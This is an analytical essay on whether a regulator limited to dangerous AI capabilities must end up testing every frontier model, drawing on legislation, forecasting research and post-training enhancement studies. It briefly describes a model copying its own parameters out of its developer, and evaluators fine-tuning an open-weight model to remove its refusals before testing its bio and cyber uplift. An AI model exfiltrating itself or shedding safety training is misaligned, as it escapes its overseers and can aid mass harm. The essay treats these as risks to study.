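# Whether an Authority Limited to Dangerous AI Capabilities Must Inspect Every Frontier Training Run

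## The narrow mandate and the argument that it cannot stay narrow

A narrow custodian is an authority whose legal mandate covers only a short list of dangerous AI capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm. Examples include giving substantial help with making a biological weapon and carrying out a large cyberattack without human direction. The custodian's powers apply once a model reaches a set level, or threshold, of such an ability. Its mandate excludes everything else AI does, such as translation or tax advice.

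A narrow mandate promises protection against catastrophe with little burden on everyone else. When four US senators proposed such a plan in April 2024, Senator Jack Reed's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, paired federal safeguards against misuse of the most advanced models with a promise not to discourage innovation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a language model able to give instructions for making bioweapons and an AI for cancer screening deserve opposite treatment, and that international projects should speed up the helpful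 kind.

The objection is that such a mandate cannot stay narrow in practice. Dangerous capabilities are hard to foresee, and people can bring them out after testing ends. The only way to know a model is harmless is to test it, so the authority ends up inspecting all frontier AI development to govern a small part of it.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what happens to it afterwards

A frontier run is a training run that aims for capabilities at or near the strongest that exist at the time. It starts with pretraining, which can take months. The developer feeds enormous amounts of text through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming because they help with prediction, not because the developer specified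 them, which is one reason developers do not know exactly what the model can do when the run ends.

Reinforcement learning comes next and counts as part of the frontier run. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem. A procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at around this point.

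The developer's staff then use the model for their own code and research before any customer has access. At release, the developer may sell access and keep the parameters on its own servers, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify. After release, users fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, specialised set of examples), connect it to search engines or other software, or write programs that make many copies work together. A custodian has to decide at which of these points it will inspect the model.

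### The senators' framework of 2024

The plan by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King named four risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would cover a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The model would also have to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

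Developers would notify the authority before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would need an evaluation and a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, allowing open publication of low-risk models and restricting riskier ones to vetted customers or limited public use.

The senators' proposal would let evaluators ask about only four things, but they would do so for every sufficiently large general-purpose model, whatever its intended use. The text has no exemption for models that look harmless, so a chatbot for homework help would need a licence if its training crossed the threshold.

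The bill that followed in December 2024, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), took the same approach. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill (S. 5616), December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
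| Models | Above 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or intended for a listed field | Much the same, if users in the United States can reach them |
| During development | Notice before training; safeguards and security | Standards for adversarial testing and for security, with reports on compliance |
| Before release | Evaluation and a licence | The developer runs the office's evaluation and sends in the results; the office may open a review of up to 90 days |
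| Power to stop a release | Refusal of a licence | Prohibition, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly defying it |

The bill limited the office's subject matter more strictly than the framework had. It barred the office from requiring evaluations for any other risk, and it measured danger against what a person could do toward such a weapon or attack without one of the covered models. Its procedure was more lenient. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) describes the evaluation as a "take-home test" for developers, with a presumption of approval. The bill never became law, and AGORA's entry on the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct.

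Its definition of "deploy" covered only giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally for any length of time without triggering the review. Drafters have since tried to close that gap. Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill, defines catastrophic risk by the scale of harm and counts risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

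A month after the framework appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of highly capable AI, welcomed it and asked for a wider mandate. It wanted the framework to add model autonomy, the risk that a model itself does damage, for example by copying its own parameters out of the company. Since that could happen in training or internal use, MIRI asked for evaluations during development too.

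According to MIRI, a test for misuse looks for particular dangerous actions, while a test for autonomy has to establish the full range of what a model can do. If that is right, adding autonomy to the list would turn a narrow examination into a general one, even though the statute would still look narrow on paper.

MIRI also doubted that the compute threshold would remain effective. It cited an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later and would fall below a fixed threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises a similar worry about rules based on a model's characteristics and proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead, as American law does in insurance and finance. That avoids having to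 define which models to regulate, but it requires supervising whole firms, which is close to what critics of the narrow mandate fear.

### The argument in five steps

1. Nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities a model will have.
2. People can unlock capabilities in a model after its tests are over.
3. So anyone who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability must show it by testing, and must show it again later.
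4. The custodian cannot know in advance which models to test, so it must test all frontier runs and all releases.
5. Whoever must test everything has de facto jurisdiction over everything, that is, practical power over a field that the law does not formally grant.

Each step has its own section below. *How well dangerous capabilities can be predicted before testing* covers step 1; *How capabilities are unlocked after a model has been tested* covers step 2; *What it takes to show that a model lacks a capability* covers step 3; *How many runs and releases would have to be tested, and when* covers step 4; and *Whether the power to inspect becomes power over the whole field* covers step 5. The sections after those return to step 4 by examining possible ways to avoid testing everything.

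### Where the first two steps come from

Steps 1 and 2 come from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors, who were arguing for regulation, came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper names three difficulties in regulating frontier models: stopping misuse of a released model, stopping models from spreading through theft or publication, and what it calls the unexpected capabilities problem, which is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, both during development and after release.

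The paper's evidence for unpredictability came from language models. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes improve less smoothly. Researchers had seen sudden jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The paper acknowledged that some researchers attributed the jumps to how the tests are scored, but replied that an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with a maths answer, which is either right or wrong.

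Users can discover or apply techniques that make a model more capable after it is finished. Telling a model to reason step by step improves its answers, as does giving it access to a calculator or a search engine. Fine-tuning improves performance on a chosen task, and AI companies already sell it as a service. None of these techniques requires repeating the original training run, yet the resulting system can do more than the one the evaluators saw.

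The group's conclusion from these premises looks a lot like step 4. They argued that regulation should reach models that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many of the precautions have to start before anyone knows. They found no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and accepted that any legal definition "will likely be overinclusive". But they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and suggested 10^26 operations as a possible first threshold. They estimated that a run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for general readers, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the rules to reach only a handful of well-resourced companies.

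They also saw the danger described in step 5, warning that regulators might stretch the list of dangerous capabilities over time. They called this "regulatory creep" and suggested that legislatures write the criteria into the statute. They also warned that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse the power to hold back models. They see these risks as reasons to build in checks, while opponents of a narrow custodian see them as a reason to doubt that one could exist at all.

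### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Step 3 depends on a difference in logic. For a given model and dangerous task, let E be the set of all ways of using the model, covering every prompt, tool, round of fine-tuning, number of copies and computing budget, and let T be the threshold.

- The model *has* the capability if at least one way of using it in E brings its performance to T or above.
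- The model *lacks* the capability if every way of using it in E leaves its performance below T.

One demonstration settles the first claim. If an evaluator gets the model to produce a working attack, the argument is over. The second claim is about every member of E, and nobody can try them all. Evaluators can fail a thousand times and still not have tried the method that works. (How much a run of failures does tell us is a matter of statistics, which the section on showing absence works through.)

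E also grows. When somebody invents a better way to connect a model to tools, that method joins E for every model whose parameters are still in circulation. A finding that a capability is present remains valid because the method that revealed it still works, but a finding of absence becomes outdated because it covers only the methods that existed at the time of the evaluation. Step 3 includes "again later" for this reason.

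If the law measures danger against what people could do without the model, as the 2024 bill did, a capability can stop counting as dangerous once the same help is available elsewhere, even if the model has not changed.

In practice, it is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability even before evaluators have run every possible test. When a model fails a test, it may be incapable, but the evaluators may also have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or run into its training to refuse. They may also have tested for the wrong threat. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) rates it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out everything a system can do.

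The same paper describes a partial remedy. Evaluators can test a version of the model that has had no refusal training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, and so draw out more of its capability than an outside attacker could. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. But evaluators have this advantage only while attackers lack the same access, and attackers gain that access if someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them.

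### From testing everything to governing everything

Step 4 depends on an unstated premise. If the custodian does not know which models are dangerous, it has to test all of them only if missing even one is unacceptable. Tax authorities also do not know in advance which returns are false, and they audit only a fraction. The comparison is imperfect, because a missed model could contribute to the release of a pathogen, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. Still, how much risk of a miss is tolerable is a judgement about harm and cost that does not follow from steps 1 to 3.

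The word "everything" changes meaning in step 5. The custodian in step 4 tests all frontier runs and releases, which are a small part of what people do with AI. A hospital that trains a modest model to read X-rays has no dealings with the custodian. But many ordinary products run on frontier models, so a decision to hold back one model would affect companies that the custodian has never inspected. The field in step 5 therefore includes more than the licensed developers but less than all of AI.

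Testing is also a different power from deciding. A customs service may X-ray every container in a port for weapons without gaining any say over the price of the goods inside, though the inspections can delay them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), a critic's account, reports that the major developers have mostly not objected to government access for testing. Its concern is what follows the testing, such as officials imposing conditions through government contracts without a licensing law.

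The 2024 bill put the power to prohibit a release and the duty to submit test results in separate clauses, and Congress could have enacted the duty alone. The 2026 US executive order on frontier AI suggests the two might not have stayed separate for long. Its evaluations were voluntary, but according to the Cato Institute, they did not stop the White House from using export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

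## How well dangerous capabilities can be predicted before testing

Step 1 of the argument is that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities a model will have. If a custodian could forecast them from a model's size or early results, it would only have to test the models with worrying forecasts, and the later steps of the argument would have little basis.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

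*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a model's general performance with its particular skills. A model's loss, or average error at predicting text, falls so regularly with scale that a developer can predict the loss for a given budget before training. Particular skills improve less regularly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model did so 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

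A model's overall loss is easier to predict than its skill at a specific task such as addition, because loss averages over everything in the training text, and addition is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to forecasting, where a season's average weather is easier to predict than the weather on any one day.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also points out that a model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. This problem is smaller for a narrow custodian than for a general regulator, because the custodian has a short list of abilities to test for. The problem would grow if the mandate expanded to include model autonomy, as MIRI wanted.

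*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought the word "emergent" into the debate, applying it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Its dozens of examples include Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google later scaled up much the same design to 540 billion parameters, and that model, PaLM, scored above chance. This result undercut a plausible explanation from the people who knew GPT-3 best.

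A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the abruptness comes from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a task has L steps that must all be right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a task of 20 steps, a smooth rise in p produces this:

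| Success on each step | Success on the whole 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1% |
| 0.85 | about 4% |
| 0.90 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | about 36% |

The left-hand column shows steady improvement, but the right-hand column alone shows a model that can hardly do the task followed by one that does it a third of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, the small models also scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

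Wei and colleagues had already found that small models with near-random scores assigned more probability to the right answers as the models grew. But they noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought scoring methods did not fully explain why abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

The scoring argument implies that the custodian should measure success on each step of an attack as well as on the whole, because performance on the steps improves visibly long before it does on the whole.

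A capability that improves smoothly at each step can still be hard for the authority to forecast on a whole task. Suppose an evaluator forecasts that a model will succeed at each step of a 20-step task with probability 0.95, give or take 0.02. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the model's chance of completing the task is anywhere from 23% to 54%. Multiplying the per-step probabilities hides early progress on the whole task, and it also magnifies small forecasting errors.

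### Forecasts from small models and unfinished ones

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines why it has been hard to predict from scale how well models perform on actual tasks, as opposed to their loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in loss in 39% of cases. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

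Dangerous capabilities are hard to predict largely because small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution, so that even weak models scored above zero. They then fitted one curve relating scores to both model size and amount of help, and used it to forecast how a large model would score with no help.

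Across several model families and three sets of maths and exam questions, forecasts with hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve. In one case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models of a family predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints missed by 3 points. In another case, models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's compute were enough to forecast its score on school maths problems to within 3 points.

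This is the best evidence against step 1, but it has limits that matter for a custodian. Only one of the families was a true ladder, a series of models of different sizes that share one training recipe. The good results on that ladder depended on training most of the small models three times. With a single run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs worked solutions, which are easy to get for a maths exam, but a worked solution to a bioweapons task is close to being the hazard itself. van Adrichem and colleagues left safety evaluations, and tasks in which a model acts over many steps, to future work.

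Forecasters can also start from a partly trained model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well checkpoints, copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved early in training, predicted each next word of expert solutions. Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, it forecast the model's scores at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice tests with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Its largest error was 6.9 points, on a test where the compute forecast happened to be almost exactly right. These results come from one model, and the tests are much easier than any that would concern the authority. The authority would also need access to a developer's checkpoints during training, which is already a form of inspection.

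*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that when small language models learn to copy repeated sequences, one internal component reliably forms before the ability does. In 30 small training runs, an alarm triggered by that component came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run.

Howe then tried to make his method fail. He built an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else, and trained ten models that could not acquire the copying ability. The method gave a false alarm for all ten. A version that also required an early trace of the copying behaviour gave none. Howe claims only that the approach works in small models, for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified. Extending it to help with pathogens would first require finding the component that precedes that ability.

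According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, fine-tuning on a task also lets forecasters see a trend earlier, because it makes the ability to do the task show up in less capable models.

### Forecasts from general ability

A custodian might hope to avoid all this by using scores that developers already publish. Studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, while new models come out far more often. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes fitting a regression on older models to predict the results of these studies from public benchmark scores, then using it to estimate the harm from each new minor version. Human trials would remain for spot checks and for models whose estimate crosses a set level. The method assumes that the link between benchmarks and harm in older models also holds for new ones.

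There is some evidence that a model's general ability helps predict its scores on particular tests. A 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, extracts a few underlying abilities from a large collection of benchmark results and combines them with model scale. This method predicts scores outside the range of its data better than existing approaches based on scale.

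The link can also fail, as a test by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions shows. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimated how well new models would do on hard questions from their answers to easy ones. A language model compared those answers with the answers of models from the previous half-year. The method worked well for models from late 2025 and early 2026, including in cybersecurity, where the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.39 for assuming that new models were as good as the old average.

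The researchers then ran the method on models from early 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived. Developers train reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. On maths, the error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method underestimated all five reasoning models by 2 to 3 units on the study's ability scale. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge only about halved the error.

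That prediction was too low, which is the error the authority has most reason to fear, and the error came just as developers changed their methods. It is also a reason to treat small average errors with caution, since they come mostly from periods when new models resembled the old ones.

### The cyber trend and the general index

Maths scores are a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The best record for a capability that any custodian would list comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's cybersecurity tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from autumn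 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

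If a custodian's powers had applied at a horizon of eight hours, that threshold would have been just under five doublings above the 16-minute starting point.

- At 8 months per doubling, models reach eight hours after about 39 months.
- At 4.7 months per doubling, they get there after about 23 months.

A custodian that trusted the November estimate would have expected a horizon of about 45 minutes a year later, less than a tenth of the threshold, and might reasonably have excused the next year's models from testing. Well before that year ended, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

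AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The measurements are also rough, because there are only six long tasks, AISI has human timings for only some of them, and the newest models are at the limit of what the task set can measure. Still, the estimate of the February trend stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the overshoot is hard to attribute to an unstable fit.

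Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth at that rate would give about 166 by September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 167 for OpenAI's new flagship.

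Over roughly the same period, extending a straight line could have forecast the index of general AI capability to within about a point, while AISI's cyber estimate changed by nearly half in three months and models then outpaced the new estimate too. This fits the weather comparison, since the index averages over many tasks and the cyber horizon covers one narrow domain. Results are similar for the software tasks of METR, a research nonprofit. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from them, and adding Mythos Preview only reduced it to 4 months.

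The index's trend can also break. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in early 2024 would have predicted scores that were much too low. The index and the horizon also have different units, so their forecast errors can be compared only loosely. But an authority can't rely on even a good forecast of the index to predict cyber ability, because the cyber results jumped while the index stayed on trend.

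### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

The original scaling laws relate a model's loss to the resources used in pretraining. When pretraining was nearly all of a model's training, pretraining compute was a fair but imperfect guide to what the model could do. Wei and colleagues noted, for example, that better data could make an ability appear with less compute.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between compute and dangerous capabilities because its effect depends on which tasks the developer chooses. Two companies can use the same amount of compute, one on mathematics and the other on finding flaws in software, and produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Capabilities can also change between checkpoints of the same model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later checkpoint that did better on cyber tasks and became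 the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. A forecast based on the model's name and size would have missed this improvement.

A model's capabilities also depend on how much computing power a user runs it with. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models.

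Repeated attempts show why training compute cannot predict this. The model in the table that gets each step right with probability 0.80 finishes the 20-step task about 1% of the time. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts with that same model, and can tell when one has worked, has a roughly 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A threshold such as the senators' 10^26 operations may still be useful for deciding which models to look at, but it does not reflect how much users will later spend on repeated attempts.

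### What step 1 requires

The debate over emergence made step 1 look as though it depended on sudden jumps, so that anyone who explained the jumps away had refuted it. It depends on something more modest. Let T be the threshold, F the forecast of a model's performance, and e the largest underestimate that the custodian has to reckon with. The custodian can safely skip the test if

F + e < T.

Step 1 is true of a model whenever the forecast error, e, is at least as large as the distance to the threshold. Whether the capability grows smoothly or in jumps matters only because jumps make e larger.

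The formula should use a larger error than the one researchers usually report. A median error of 4.3 points means that half of the forecasts missed by more. To avoid letting a dangerous model through, a custodian needs the worst plausible underestimate, including the kind that came with the first reasoning models, and nobody can estimate that from a period in which training methods stayed the same. The error also grows with time. Starting from the same 16 minutes, forecasts based on the two AISI doubling rates differ by a factor of two after one year and more than four after two.

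On this reading, step 1 is false for most AI models. A small translation model, or one several years behind the frontier, is so far below any sensible threshold for cyberattacks that even a very bad forecast would correctly place it below. Step 1 is true for a frontier model in a domain that moves as cyber did between November 2025 and May 2026, when a gap of more than ten to one between forecast and threshold turned out to be too small. The line between these cases depends partly on the custodian's choice of T, because a more cautious threshold puts more models within the forecast's range of error, so the custodian must test more of them.

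## How capabilities are unlocked after a model has been tested

A custodian that cannot forecast a model's capabilities can still test for them. Step 2 of the argument is that the test results go out of date, because people can unlock capabilities after testing. They do this with post-training enhancements, which are any improvements made after the main training run. Many of these don't change the model's parameters. How much they matter to a custodian depends on who can make them and how large the gains are.

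### What people add to a finished model

Most of the costs in this table come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed published enhancements and estimated their costs. "Inference" is the computing done when someone uses a trained model.

| Enhancement | What it adds | Who can add it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
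| Prompting | Better instructions, such as solved examples or a request to reason step by step | Any user | No training, but an answer can take ten times the computing |
| Tools and scaffolding | Software that gives the model a browser, a memory or a place to run code | Any programmer with access to the model | Programmers' time, and sometimes a little fine-tuning |
| Larger inference budget | Longer reasoning, or many attempts at the same task | Any user who can pay | Rises with every attempt |
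| Fine-tuning | Further training on specialised examples | Anyone who holds the parameters, or a customer of the developer's fine-tuning service | Typically under 1% of the original training compute, plus the work of collecting examples |
| Several agents | Software that divides a job among copies of the model | Any programmer with access to the model | The computing that each copy uses |

The software around a model is also called its harness. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes it as ordinary code that controls when the model runs and which tools it can reach. Toolformer was an early demonstration of what tools can do. Researchers fine-tuned this 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools, and it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. It could also use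 a translation system, but that did not noticeably improve its translations.

Extra inference can make up for a smaller model. One version of AlphaCode, a programming model, had 300 million parameters and generated a million candidate programs for each problem. It outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, although the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. This works best when the user has an easy way to recognise a good answer, as programmers do when they can run the code.

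Fine-tuning costs more than prompting but far less than training a new model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing that went into GPT-4. Some of the enhancements they studied needed less than 0.01 percent of that, which would be under $5,000, so far more organisations can afford them than can afford to train such a model.

### Measuring an enhancement in training compute

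A five-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a biology test. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

1. Measure the score of a model that took C operations to train.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
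3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step-by-step prompting improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model on a set of school maths problems more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters would have. Google trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 540 ÷ 62, or nearly 9, and the prompt required no further training.

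Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These figures are rough. PaLM's largest version had too little training for its size, which made scaling look less useful and the prompt look better, and the same calculation with newer models gave smaller gains. The review also relied on other people's experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. One estimate was 1.2 million, for a model that Google had fine-tuned on scientific papers and whose final answers were chosen by a vote among its own responses. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates were implausibly high. Estimates become very large when more compute barely improves a score, because matching almost any enhancement would then take an enormous amount of compute.

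The measure also does not work for agents, because no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web or run a program. It is best read as a record of how cheap large improvements already were in 2023.

Even a modest gain undermines a compute threshold such as the senators' 10^26 operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is well below that threshold, but an enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute makes it perform the relevant task like an unenhanced model trained with 10^26. Davidson and colleagues point out that many enhancements help only in a narrow domain. That would reassure a general regulator, but it is less reassuring for an authority limited to dangerous capabilities, because one enhancement in one listed domain is enough to create the problem the authority exists to prevent.

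### The same model under two harnesses

A measurement from September 2026 shows how much a harness can affect a recent model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results under two harnesses, published on the same day.

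Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. These are three of the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tried:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
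|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run also cost less. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher under the better harness than it did at maximum effort under the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that a comparison widely shared at the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been run under the Standard harness.

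OpenAI had already found the same effect in Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

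OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra support the same conclusion. The games are harmless and their rules are fixed, so a gain of this size may not carry over to cyberattacks or biology. It should still worry a custodian, because it required no new invention. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. An evaluator who had tested Sol with the official harness alone would have underestimated what customers could already do with it, so a certificate based on that test would have been wrong when it was issued.

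A model can build its own scaffolding too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code, and the model built tools for each game, including planners, search programs and, for longer games, small software libraries.

### When enhancement adds little

Gains are much less reliable in the domains a custodian would list. A larger token budget helped GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber tasks, but the most thorough attempt to draw out a model's full capabilities found surprisingly small gains in cybersecurity.

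Before OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They first used further reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability, then trained it on specialised tasks with a web browser or a computer terminal.

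In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one internal test, and about the same as o3 on tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Letting several copies of the model answer each question and vote did not raise its scores.

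In cybersecurity, the gain from specialised training was within the margin of error. Every version of the model failed all the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave hints. The team's other methods, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Retrying helped more, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but each failure against a live system risks discovery.

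Wallace and colleagues' explanation helps in judging step 2. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the cyber tests, the original model had never refused and made little use of the browser. It failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in that kind of work. Specialised training adds less when the developer has already made most of the available improvements.

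OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either domain. This is good evidence about one model in August 2025, though it comes from the company that wanted to release it. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training sets were small and their scaffolding was simple. They cite earlier work in which software that delegated tasks to several agents did better. They also warn that if progress continues, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

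### What a certificate covers and when it lapses

If the custodian tests a model and certifies that it is below the threshold, the certificate can cover only that model with the enhancements used in the test. It should list the model version, the harness and tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, and any fine-tuning the testers did.

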